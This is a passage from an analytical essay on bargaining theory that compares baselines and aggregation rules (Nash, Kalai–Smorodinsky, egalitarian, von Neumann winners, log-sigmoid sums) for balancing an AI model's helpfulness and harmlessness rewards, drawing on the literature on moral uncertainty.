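The existing model has a better claim to be a non-arbitrary baseline, because the company can actually keep it in service if a training run fails. As a disagreement point for a single prompt, however, it can prevent any change in expected rewards. Suppose the existing model gives completion a 70% of the time, b 20% and c 10%, with expected rewards of 2.2 for helpfulness and −0.2 for harmlessness. Every lottery over the three completions has expected rewards that add up to 2, so none can improve one principle's reward without reducing the other's. Any acceptable agreement must therefore keep the same expected rewards, even if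 the earlier training was careless.

A new model can match the existing one more easily on average than on every prompt, because a gain on one prompt can offset a loss on another. The existing model is therefore a sensible baseline for deciding whether to replace it. A company could require the new model to be at least as helpful and as harmless on average. This requirement helps decide whether to release that model, but it doesn't show that the old balance between the principles was right.

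### Baselines computed from the options

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't look for a fact about disagreement between moral theories. They look for a disagreement point that makes bargaining theory give satisfactory advice, and they suggest three kinds:

- The anti-utopia point, which combines each theory's lowest payoff, either over all the options or over the Pareto frontier alone.
- The random dictator point, the expected result of a lottery in which each theory's chance of choosing equals the person's credence in it.
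- An exogenous point, which the payoffs of the options don't determine. It could be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

These candidates can lead to the same result. For a, b and c, suppose A has weight p and B has weight 1 − p. The random dictator point is (4p − 1, 3 − 4p), because A would choose a and B would choose c. The anti-utopia point is (−1, −1), and the weighted Nash solution with that disagreement point also gives expected rewards of (4p − 1, 3 − 4p). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that this always happens when two theories rank two options in opposite ways. It also happens with the three options here because b lies on the line between a and c.

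When a compromise is better than a lottery between the extremes, the two baselines can lead to different choices. In the earlier example with payoffs of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the compromise wins for weights from 0.3 to 0.7 with the anti-utopia point as the baseline, but only from about 0.44 to 0.56 with the random dictator point. With the random dictator point, the weights enter the calculation twice, as exponents and as chances in the lottery, so a small lead in credence has a larger effect. Dropping the exponents widens the range only slightly, to 0.42 to 0.58.

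#### Options that nobody would choose

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a reason to compute the anti-utopia point on the Pareto frontier only. In their example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether animals have moral status. Four applications have the following payoffs:

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
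| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are clearly not a serious contender, so their presence shouldn't affect the choice among the other three options. But if the anti-utopia point is computed over every option, they lower it from (10, 0) to (−50, 0). With equal credences and the baseline at (10, 0), the Nash product is 5 × 9 = 45 for disease eradication and 0 for cash transfers. With the baseline at (−50, 0), the products are 65 × 9 = 585 and 60 × 10 = 600, so Abdullah should fund cash transfers. The all-species theory loses bargaining power because the applications include one that it rates very low. Computing the baseline only over options on the Pareto frontier keeps it at (10, 0) and avoids the reversal.

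The restriction still allows extreme options if they are efficient. Suppose a model can also give a completion with rewards of 3.1 for helpfulness and −20 for harmlessness. It is slightly more helpful than a, so it is on the frontier, and the anti-utopia point falls from (−1, −1) to (−1, −20). With equal weights, the Nash solution then moves from expected rewards of (1, 1) to a, where the product of gains is 4 × 19 = 76. The outcome becomes less harmless because of a very dangerous completion that the rule doesn't select. A language model can write almost anything, so developers should expect such completions.

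The restriction also works poorly without lotteries. On the frontier formed by a, b and c, completion a has the lowest harmlessness reward and c the lowest helpfulness reward. Each therefore has a Nash product of 0 when measured from the anti-utopia point, and only b's is positive. If b weren't available, the rule couldn't rank a and c. Nash's rule would select a lottery between them, but training scores each completion separately.

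Finding a principle's best or worst completion means searching for extreme rewards. In practice, errors in a learned reward model are likely to produce some of them. A random dictator point for helpfulness might therefore depend on a completion that exploits such an error.

#### When a low weight decides the outcome

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also work out when a theory with very little credence can dictate the choice. They call this possibility fanaticism, and illustrate it with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects don't suffer but devotes nearly everything to helping them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Suppose theory 1 prefers option a1, theory 2 prefers option a2, and the person's credences are p1 and p2. If these are the only options apart from lotteries between them, the Nash solution selects a2 outright when

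p2/p1 > (S1/G1) × (G2/S2).

Here S1 and S2 are each theory's stakes (the difference between its payoffs from the two options), and G1 and G2 are how much each theory gains from a2 compared with disagreement. The first fraction is small if disagreement would be far worse than a2 for theory 1. The second equals 1 if disagreement is exactly as bad as a1 for theory 2.

Suppose harmlessness has a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness a weight of 0.1. A refusal has payoffs of 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, and a full answer has the reverse. The disagreement payoff for helpfulness is 0. If the disagreement payoff for harmlessness is −12, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1/12 × 1, or about 0.08. The ratio of the weights is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the rule selects the full answer every time. The effect appears gradually as the baseline falls:

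| Disagreement payoff for harmlessness | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| −6 | 30% |
| −12 | 0% |

The anti-utopia point would be (0, 0) here. This makes the first fraction's denominator 0, so the condition can't hold, and the less weighty principle gets only its 10% chance.

Kaczmarek and colleagues count resistance to fanaticism as an advantage of bargaining, because Nash's rule is scale-invariant. That argument doesn't cover a baseline that is terrible for the more credible theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is objectionable and whether their condition holds in realistic cases. Whether it holds depends on the disagreement point, and they write that no choice of disagreement point seems "uniquely compelling".

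#### Axioms that determine the baseline

Vartiainen takes a more ambitious route for two parties. He applies versions of Nash's axioms to a pair of points, a solution s and a reference point r, and proves that only one rule satisfies them. It chooses both points from the feasible set to maximise

(s1 − r1)(s2 − r2),

where s is better than r for both parties. The reference point thus follows from the axioms, and nobody has to supply a story about disagreement.

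The result still depends on bad options. Suppose the feasible set contains a, c, a useless completion with rewards of (−1, −1), and every lottery over these three. The rule selects the useless completion as r and (1, 1), the midpoint of a and c, as s. If the useless completion is also harmful, with rewards of (−1, −5), the rule still selects it as r but selects a as s, with a product of 4 × 4 = 16. In both cases the useless completion is no better than a or c under either principle, yet making it more harmful moves the solution from a compromise to the full answer. Vartiainen's axioms determine a unique baseline, but they don't prevent the problem that led Greaves and Cotton-Barratt to the Pareto frontier.

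Vartiainen also mentions earlier work on reference functions, which calculate a reference point from the feasible set. Many such functions are possible, and the same solution axioms can lead to a different outcome with each one. A developer therefore needs a reason beyond those axioms to prefer one function.

#### The worst possible state

Kaneko and Nakamura's *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979) measures everyone's gains from a state that is worst for all of them. This baseline doesn't change when an application arrives or a model samples another completion. No one's gain from it is negative, so the product can rank every state.

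OpenAI's safety score for training GPT-5 has something like a natural zero, because its minimum has a fixed meaning. Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, but the log-sigmoid sum converts them to win probabilities, which can't fall below 0. That zero is easier to defend as a baseline than the reference completion, which still determines how much each improvement raises the sum.

Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that a tiny change for someone very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose two people's gains over the worst state are 0.01 and 100. Changing them to 0.02 and 51 raises the product from 1 to 1.02, even though one person gains 0.01 and the other loses 49.

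Ng's objection applies to win probabilities too. Under the log-sigmoid sum, raising one win probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as raising another from 0.5 to 1. The first change looks less trivial on the reward scale, where it takes an increase of about 0.7 units, while no finite reward achieves the second. How serious the objection is for training therefore depends on whether reward or win probability better measures what matters.

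### Moral arguments for a starting point

A baseline can be factual and still unfair. In an example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, a pianist and a trumpeter live in adjoining flats and want to divide their evenings for practice. Each would most like to play alone. If they can't agree, the trumpeter would rather have both play than neither, while the pianist would prefer silence. Braithwaite's analysis gives the trumpeter more evenings because he minds the noise less.

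In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejects this kind of advantage as a basis for justice. The trumpeter loses less from disagreement because he tolerates noise, but that doesn't give him a stronger claim to the evenings. The same objection applies when the bargaining is between principles. If a developer uses a very unhelpful refusal as the disagreement point, the resulting compromise favors helpfulness less because the fallback scores poorly on it, even though the user's request is no less important.

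David Gauthier tries to correct the starting point of bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His argument doesn't depend on his bargaining rule, which differs from Nash's. In one of his stories, slave owners offer to stop using force if the slaves agree to continue serving them. Both sides would be better off than under slavery, but once free, the former slaves have no reason to keep an agreement that only coercion made attractive. Gauthier therefore requires the starting point to exclude advantages that people have gained by making others worse off. Others usually count as worse off if they would have fared better in the absence of the people who gained.

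For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to this comparison is a case where the user gets no answer and the model affects nobody else. This gives a moral reason for using a refusal as the baseline for harmlessness, since third parties shouldn't be worse off because the model answered. But this baseline doesn't work with the Nash product. If harmlessness means only that the answer harms nobody, no completion can improve on a refusal, so the gain for harmlessness is at most 0. Every acceptable completion then has a product of 0, however helpful it is.

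Gauthier's requirement works better here as a constraint. The developer could exclude completions that leave third parties significantly worse off than no answer would, then rank the rest by helpfulness. That would still require judgement about small risks and about information the user could easily find elsewhere.

#### Shares in proportion to credence

Another moral approach gives each party a fair share of resources before bargaining begins. In an essay for the Happier Lives Institute, Michael Plant gives each moral theory a representative who controls a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in the theory. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, develops this into an economic model in which the representatives own their shares and can trade them. If someone has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours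 future generations, the two representatives will spend 60% and 40% of their donations on those causes, unless a trade would benefit both.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the outcome without any trade as the disagreement point, which needn't be the final outcome. In their example, a donor is equally torn between two theories, one in favour of creating happy people and the other opposed to creating anyone. If each theory's representative spends half the money on its favourite cause, the fertility and contraception programmes cancel out, and the result is worth 0 on both theories. Spending everything on malaria nets is worth 3 on each theory, so the representatives agree to do that.

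A guaranteed share of the money is a different baseline from a chance of controlling all of it, even if the percentages match. Lloyd considers a global health theory whose utility is the square root of the share of donations it receives, while the other theory's utility is proportional to its share. For the health theory, a guaranteed 36% is as good as a 60% chance of everything, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The weighted Nash solution gives global health about half the money if the baseline is the random dictator point, about 43% if it is the anti-utopia point, and 60% if it is a guaranteed 60%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get a smaller share because it is risk-averse.

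Lloyd also objects to choosing a disagreement point because of the verdicts it produces. In his theory, the baseline follows from the prior idea that each representative owns a fair share, and he can apply the same idea to new cases. But he needs a separate argument that ownership is the right model for moral uncertainty. He bases it on an analogy with scarcity, where markets let people with conflicting preferences trade until nobody can gain without someone else losing.

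#### Dividing a single answer

An answer is harder to divide than money. If helpfulness has a 60% share and harmlessness a 40% share, the model can't satisfy both by writing 60% of the dangerous instructions and then refusing. The partial instructions might be enough to cause harm but too incomplete to help a legitimate user.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a flooded mine that has giraffes in one shaft and canaries in another. One moral theory favours using the bricks to block the giraffes' shaft, and the other favours blocking the canaries'. Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill all the animals, which both theories consider the worst outcome. Kaczmarek and colleagues, like Lloyd, therefore suggest dividing the chance to decide. Each theory's representative gets a lottery ticket with a probability of winning equal to the person's credence in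 that theory, and the representatives can make agreements before the draw.

In the mine, blocking the giraffes' shaft is worth 10 to each theory, and blocking the canaries' shaft is worth 20 to the first theory and 5 to the second. With equal credences, the lottery is therefore worth 15 to the first and 7.5 to the second. Leaving both shafts open saves some animals in each and is worth 16 to the first and 8 to the second, so both representatives prefer it to the lottery and agree to it in advance.

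For completions a, b and c, a lottery that gives helpfulness's preferred completion a 60% chance has expected rewards of 1.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness. Completion b gives 1 for each, so a representative of helpfulness would reject it in favor of the lottery. No other lottery over the three completions is better for both rewards, so the user would get the full answer 60% of the time and the cautious reply otherwise.

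Some people will find it absurd to leave a dangerous answer to chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about a similar case, in which a person has 10% credence in a theory that recommends pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One of them finds it plausible to push him with a 10% probability, while another finds this wildly unattractive. They offer an alternative in which the lottery stays hypothetical, and if the representatives can't agree on a definite action, the person does whatever was most likely to win. With a 60% share for helpfulness, the model would then always give the full answer, and the 40% share for harmlessness would have no effect on that prompt.

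Shares make more sense across many prompts. Lloyd proposes a separate lottery for each indivisible unit of a resource. If each prompt is a unit, a 40% share of 1,000 prompts would give harmlessness control of about 400. Its representative could trade control of ordinary prompts for control of borderline ones, much as the theories do in Jenny's joint bargain. The developer would then need a single objective covering all the prompts.

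Setting the size of the shares remains a problem when the principles are helpfulness and harmlessness. Credences can set the shares for rival moral theories, because a person can be 60% confident that one is true. But helpfulness and harmlessness are goals the developer wants the model to meet together, so credences don't apply to them. Equal shares aren't neutral either, since splitting harmlessness into two principles would raise its total share from a half to two thirds. The developer would have to choose the shares directly, which requires the same judgement as choosing explicit weights.

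### Letting the parties choose

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash no longer treats the disagreement point as given. Each party first commits to a threat, which it must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the parties bargain from there. Vartiainen cites a related result by Kalai and Rosenthal (1978), in which the parties choose the disagreement point under a fixed arbitration rule and the resulting game has a unique equilibrium outcome. Such a baseline comes from the parties' own incentives, so no outsider has to choose it.

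To apply the idea to a single answer, suppose representatives of helpfulness and harmlessness each name a completion as a threat, and a coin flip decides which one the user gets if they don't agree. If they name their favourites, a and c, the disagreement point is (1, 1). They gain nothing from bargaining, so the expected rewards remain (1, 1).

Now suppose the model could also write a completion with rewards of 2 for helpfulness and −6 for harmlessness. This completion is worse than a under both principles, but it is a better threat. If the representative of helpfulness names it, the disagreement point becomes (0.5, −1.5), and the Nash solution on the line between a and c gives helpfulness an expected reward of 2 and harmlessness 0. Each party's share on that line depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so a party benefits from a threat that lowers its own reward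 by 1 unit and the other party's by 5.

Rational threats therefore give influence to the kind of option that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt exclude from their baseline. They also reward the ability to damage the other party, which Rawls and Gauthier object to. A developer who simulated this procedure would weaken training's protection against harm because the model could cause more of it.

Threats also require someone who can commit to them and benefit from them, such as a person or government, and a standard of harmlessness can't do either. A developer could build two software agents to negotiate on behalf of the principles, but would then have to decide which threats they could make. Allowing them to threaten any completion would encourage destructive threats, and a rule against those would need its own moral baseline.

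### Reasonable without being unique

The strongest reply to all these difficulties is that a baseline needn't be unique to be justified. A country can have good reasons to set the voting age at 18, and to rule out 5 and 40, without being able to prove that 17 would be wrong. Similarly, a developer might reject a reference that depends on one absurd sample and still accept several others.

This reply is most convincing when all the defensible references lead to the same result. For a, b and c, the log-sigmoid sum ranks b first whenever the helpfulness reference minus the harmlessness reference is between −2 and 2. Suppose the developer can defend any helpfulness reference from 0 to 1.5 and any harmlessness reference from 0 to 1. The difference is then between −1 and 1.5, so b always wins. If harmlessness references of up to 3 are also defensible, the difference can be as low as −3, and c sometimes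 wins. The developer then knows to work out more carefully how harmless an answer must be before it counts as good.

Limiting baselines to an acceptable range still leaves some prompts where the preferred completion depends on which baseline is used. These are likely to be the borderline requests where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most, so the choice of baseline can still matter a great deal. A developer could also adjust the range until it produced the answer they wanted.

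Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method is open to the charge of circularity, since they judge a disagreement point by whether its advice is satisfactory. In the published version of their paper, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, they also require a "reasonably simple and elegant" point, which rules out a different baseline for every case. Testing a general rule against judgements about cases is normal in ethics. It becomes circular only if a developer then cites the baseline as independent support for the same judgements. To avoid this, the developer could choose reference completions using prompts on which people broadly agree about the best answer, then check them on other prompts.

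Different baselines also suit different decisions. The existing model's average rewards are a good minimum when a company is deciding whether to release a replacement. Giving no answer is a natural comparison for harm to third parties, if the developer uses it as a constraint. For moral theories, a lottery in proportion to credence has a clearer rationale than the anti-utopia point, if the person accepts either randomising or following the most likely winner. The anti-utopia point on the Pareto frontier suits a short, fixed list, such as Abdullah's grant applications, better than it suits everything a language model might write. A worst possible state gives a stable zero when each score has a fixed minimum with a clear meaning.

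In the log-sigmoid sum, the reference completion sets a standard for what counts as good under each principle. It isn't the disagreement point, so none of these arguments directly identifies the right one, and the developer should defend the choice as a standard. Evidence about whether users find an answer adequate could support a helpfulness reference, and expert assessments of how much an answer would help an attacker could support a harmlessness reference. Two developers could accept all this evidence and still set the standards at different levels.

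## Aggregation rules that need no baseline or depend on it less

A developer who can't defend one reference completion over another could look for an aggregation rule that doesn't need a reference. Several exist, but most need something else, such as a common unit for the principles or a set of options over which to measure each principle's stakes.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum of raw rewards needs no baseline, but its weights set a fixed exchange rate between the principles. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4, a gain of 6 units of helpfulness makes up for a loss of 9 units of harmlessness, and a gain of 60 makes up for a loss of 90. The log-sigmoid sum limits such exchanges. A developer could also limit them in a weighted sum by excluding completions below some level of harmlessness, but that level would be a baseline.

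A sum can also fail to pick out a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half of a population assigns three options rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 0.5 and 1. Each option has an average reward of 0.5, so all three tie under the sum. The product of the two groups' rewards is 0.25 for the middle option and 0 for the others. The product requires a zero point for each group's rewards, but in this example the zero points can be somewhat wrong without changing the result. An extreme option wins only if the constant added to one group's rewards exceeds the constant added to the other's by more than 0.5.

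The sum does better when the compromise beats a lottery between the extremes. With payoffs of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), it selects the compromise for any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, the same range as the weighted Nash solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0). Outside that range, the sum selects an extreme option, whereas Nash's rule selects a lottery.

### Equalising each theory's spread

Philosophers have a version of the weighted sum for moral uncertainty, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each theory assigns every option a number for its choiceworthiness, and the person averages these numbers, weighted by their credence in each theory. The theories need a common unit, and one way to get it is to rescale their numbers so that every theory has the same range (the gap between the best and worst options) or variance over some set of options.

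Dividing each theory's gains over its worst option by the theory's range removes the need for a zero point, but it makes the result depend on which options are included, as Abdullah's grant programme shows. With equal credences and only the first three applications, both theories have a range of 10, and the totals are 1.4 for disease eradication and 1.0 each for cash transfers and vegan leaflets. Adding the rat experiments increases the all-species theory's range to 70. Cash transfers then win with 1.86, ahead of disease eradication at 1.83. Equalising variance instead of range produces the same reversal.

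The rat experiments also caused this reversal under Nash's rule, by lowering the anti-utopia point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that using only options on the Pareto frontier fixes the problem for both methods, so they rate the two about equal on this count.

#### The case for choiceworthiness over bargaining

In their 2019 working paper, though not in the published version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one version of this approach. One reason is the kind of caution Nash's rule shows. Suppose someone gives equal credence to theories A and B and must choose between two acts. The value of the first act depends on a fair coin toss. It is 2 on heads and 1 on tails according to A, and the reverse according to B. The second act is always worth 2 according to A and 1 according to B.

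Both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for the first act and 2 × 1 = 2 for the second, so Nash's rule ranks the first higher. The rule builds in caution about which theory is true but not about how the coin lands, so it can rate a gamble between extremes as highly as a real compromise.

Their other reason is that Nash's rule gives Jenny different advice when she considers her two decisions separately than when she considers them together. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem only if the units stay the same across the decisions. If Jenny equalises the ranges for only the decision about killing, the utilitarian theory's stake of 1 unit and the common-sense theory's stake of 19 become equal, and the two options tie. Equalising the ranges over all four combinations avoids the problem.

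Developers who normalise rewards separately for each prompt face the same difficulty. Suppose two answers to a cooking question have helpfulness rewards of 3 and 1, and harmlessness rewards of 2.00 and 2.02. Equalising the ranges on that prompt makes the difference of 0.02 count as much as the difference of 2. A common scale for all prompts would prevent this, but the developer would have to choose which prompts and completions to include. If the completions came from the reference policy, that policy would determine the relative weight of the two rewards. For example, if its harmlessness rewards had a standard deviation of 0.5 and its helpfulness rewards one of 2, each raw unit of harmlessness would count four times as much as one of helpfulness.

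Fanaticism is the main consideration in favour of bargaining, because Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find Nash's rule somewhat more resistant to it.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

Other bargaining solutions keep the disagreement point but use it differently. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if the options expand so that one party can get more at every payoff the other might receive, and the other's range of payoffs stays the same, the first party must not end up with less.

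The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where both parties get the same fraction of their maximum gains. A party's maximum gain is the most it could gain over disagreement without leaving the other worse off than disagreement. The egalitarian solution instead maximizes the smaller of the two gains, which usually means equal gains.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't need a common unit, because it compares each party's gain as a fraction of that party's maximum gain. Doubling a party's utility doubles both gains and leaves the fraction unchanged, although Garrido-Merchán lists the solution as not scale-invariant. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* lists independence of the utility scale among the properties it shares with the Nash solution. The egalitarian solution compares the gains directly, so it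 needs both a zero and a common unit. Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) connects such solutions with comparisons of utility between people.

To compare how much the three solutions depend on the disagreement point, suppose a model can give completion a, with rewards of (3, −1), completion c, with rewards of (−1, 3), or a good compromise m, with rewards of (2, 2). Lotteries are allowed. The table gives the expected rewards for principles A and B:

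| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (2.14, 1.59) | (2.25, 1.25) |
| (−3, 0) | (2, 2) | (1.25, 2.25) | (−0.25, 2.75) |

With the last disagreement point, for example, A could gain at most 5.67 and B at most 3. At (1.25, 2.25), A gains 4.25 and B gains 2.25, which is 75% of the maximum for each. The model would reach these averages by producing m three quarters of the time and c the rest.

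Nash's rule selects m whenever A's disagreement payoff is between −4 and 1.33. Moving from m towards a means B loses three units for every unit A gains, and moving towards c means A loses three for every unit B gains. Neither move raises the Nash product unless the disagreement point is quite lopsided. The other two solutions fix a ratio between the parties' gains, so even a small change in A's disagreement payoff moves them away from m.

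*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* even requires this sensitivity. Its main axioms are Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives and the condition that a party's payoff strictly increases with its disagreement payoff. For two parties, only the egalitarian solution satisfies these axioms and some standard conditions. In the table, Nash's rule fails the strict-increase condition because A's payoff stays at 2.

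Nash's rule isn't always the least sensitive to the disagreement point. If the only compromise is b, with rewards of (1, 1), the frontier is a straight line. Lowering A's disagreement payoff from 0 to −3 then reduces A's expected reward from 1 to −0.5 under both the Nash and egalitarian solutions, but only to about 0.13 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The stability in the table therefore comes largely from having a good compromise available.

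### Comparing completions with one another

Comparing the model's completions with one another also avoids the need to choose a reference completion. A von Neumann winner is defined by such comparisons. It is a lottery over completions that has at least an even chance of beating any other completion or lottery.

Munos and colleagues define a game between policies whose equilibrium is a von Neumann winner. They interpret its payoffs as the preferences of a randomly chosen person, so the method aggregates the preferences of a population. One of their examples has three equally common types of people. The first type prefers completion 2 to 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2, and each type is indifferent between the other pairs. Each completion wins two thirds of its comparisons with one alternative and loses two thirds with the other, so the solution gives each a probability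 of one third. A reward model can't represent such a cycle. If one type is slightly less common, training on a reward without a KL penalty puts all the probability on a single completion.

Zhong and colleagues estimate each party's preferences separately, average the estimates with equal weights, and find the von Neumann winner. A developer could treat principles as the parties. But with two principles and rewards that follow the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the same result as adding raw rewards, as Zhong and colleagues note for two parties. If a completion's reward exceeds a rival's by z1 under one principle and z2 under the other, its average chance of winning is above one half exactly when z1 + z2 is positive.

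When win probabilities are averaged over three principles, two can outweigh the third. Suppose a completion leads its rival by 2 units on both helpfulness and accuracy but trails by 10 on harmlessness. Its win probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and almost 0, which average 0.59. The rival therefore loses even though its total reward is 6 units higher, and making the first completion still more harmful would hardly change the average.

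One might try to restore the emphasis on satisfying every principle by counting only the cases where two principles agree on the winner. If the win probabilities are p1 and p2, the first completion's share of those cases is

p1p2/[p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)] = σ(z1 + z2).

This again ranks completions by the sum of their raw rewards. The log-sigmoid sum favours balance because it scores every completion against the same fixed reference, so removing the reference in this way also removes that preference.

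#### Where the reference policy returns

Munos and colleagues also use a version with a KL penalty that keeps both players close to a reference policy. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. For completions a, b and c, equal weights on two principles make every comparison a tie, so only the penalty matters and the equilibrium is the reference policy. If that policy gives the full answer 70% of the time, so does the equilibrium.

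Training can also depend on the reference policy through the opponent. In a summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues trained models against mixtures of the current policy and the starting model. With a large PaLM 2 model as judge, a model trained against a mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model beat one trained against the starting model alone in 84% of comparisons. Even against the starting model, the model trained only against it won less often (94%) than one trained against the current policy (98%). A fixed opponent may therefore be a poor training opponent once the model has overtaken it, though Munos and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each method.

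In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, the reference policy supplies the candidates. If that policy produces a good compromise 1% of the time, a sample of 64 completions has about a 53% chance of containing none. The paper's guarantees are therefore weaker when some completions are rare under the reference policy, and the paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general.

### Uncertain disagreement points

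A developer who finds several references defensible could treat the correct one as uncertain. Bargaining theorists have studied a similar problem, in which the parties know their options but not what will happen if they disagree. *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (Chun and Thomson, 1990) connects this problem with Nash's rule, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite it among the axiomatic justifications for that rule.

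When disagreement payoffs are uncertain, the parties can settle now using the expected payoffs or wait until they know the actual ones. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes an axiom from this literature, disagreement point concavity, under which no party should prefer to wait. Suppose the options are a, m and c, A's disagreement payoff is equally likely to be −3 or 1, and B's is 0. Under the egalitarian solution, waiting gives expected rewards of (1, 2). Settling now, with an expected disagreement payoff of −1 for A, gives (1.25, 2.25), which is better for both.

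Nash's rule gives (2, 2) either way here, but it can violate the axiom. Suppose the options lie on the straight line between a and c, and A's disagreement payoff is equally likely to be −8 or 0. A would rather wait, because waiting gives it an expected reward of 0 and settling now gives it −1. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) uses several axioms about such uncertainty to characterise a family of solutions that includes both the Nash and egalitarian ones. Uncertainty about the baseline therefore doesn't by itself determine which rule to use.

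Averaging also requires probabilities, which a developer has to choose. Take completions a, b and c, with B's reference at 0 and A's reference at either −5 or 3. If the developer averages the log-sigmoid sum over the two possibilities, the result depends on the probability of the higher reference:

| Probability that A's reference is 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | c |
| 13% to 70% | b |
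| Above 70% | a |

Averaging over references requires choosing a probability for each one instead of choosing a single reference. Equal probabilities would select b, but adding a third plausible reference could change the result, and there may be no correct set of probabilities.

Bossert and Peters examine a rule that doesn't need probabilities. Each party judges an uncertain bargain by the smaller of its possible gains, and a solution is acceptable if no alternative would raise that smaller gain for everyone. The egalitarian solution is acceptable under this rule. If each party instead judges by its larger possible gain, no solution is acceptable. The smaller-gain rule still requires a list of possible disagreement points, though, and adding an extreme one can change the smallest gain.

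Interested people who are asked for the baseline have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose a company's product team supplies A's disagreement payoff and its safety team supplies B's. On the line between a and c, Nash's rule gives A an extra half unit for every unit by which the product team exaggerates. Van Damme and Lang (2025), in *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information*, show that when each party alone knows its own disagreement payoff and the frontier is a straight line, a mechanism that always reaches an efficient outcome can't make the parties' expected utilities depend on those payoffs.

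### Recomputing the result under several references

A developer can also keep the log-sigmoid sum and check how much the reference matters, by ranking the same scored completions under several references.

Suppose the developer tries references of −3, 0 and 3 for each principle, which gives nine combinations. With completions a, b and c, each completion ranks first in three combinations. If m replaces b, m ranks first in seven, and a and c each rank first in one of the two combinations where one reference is 3 and the other is −3.

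The nine combinations aren't equally plausible, so seven out of nine doesn't mean there's a 78% chance that m is right. It would be more informative to report how far each reference can move before the winner changes, and which principle loses when it does. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa bargaining solutions by disagreement point axioms* (1991) shows that under Nash's rule, moving the disagreement point straight towards the solution leaves the solution unchanged. That doesn't carry over to the log-sigmoid sum, where raising both references equally can change the winner from a balanced completion to a lopsided one.

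On prompts where the winner changes within the defensible range, the developer can show people the competing completions and ask them to judge the trade-off directly. Searching for a better compromise may also help, since replacing b with m settled four of the six combinations in which b had lost.
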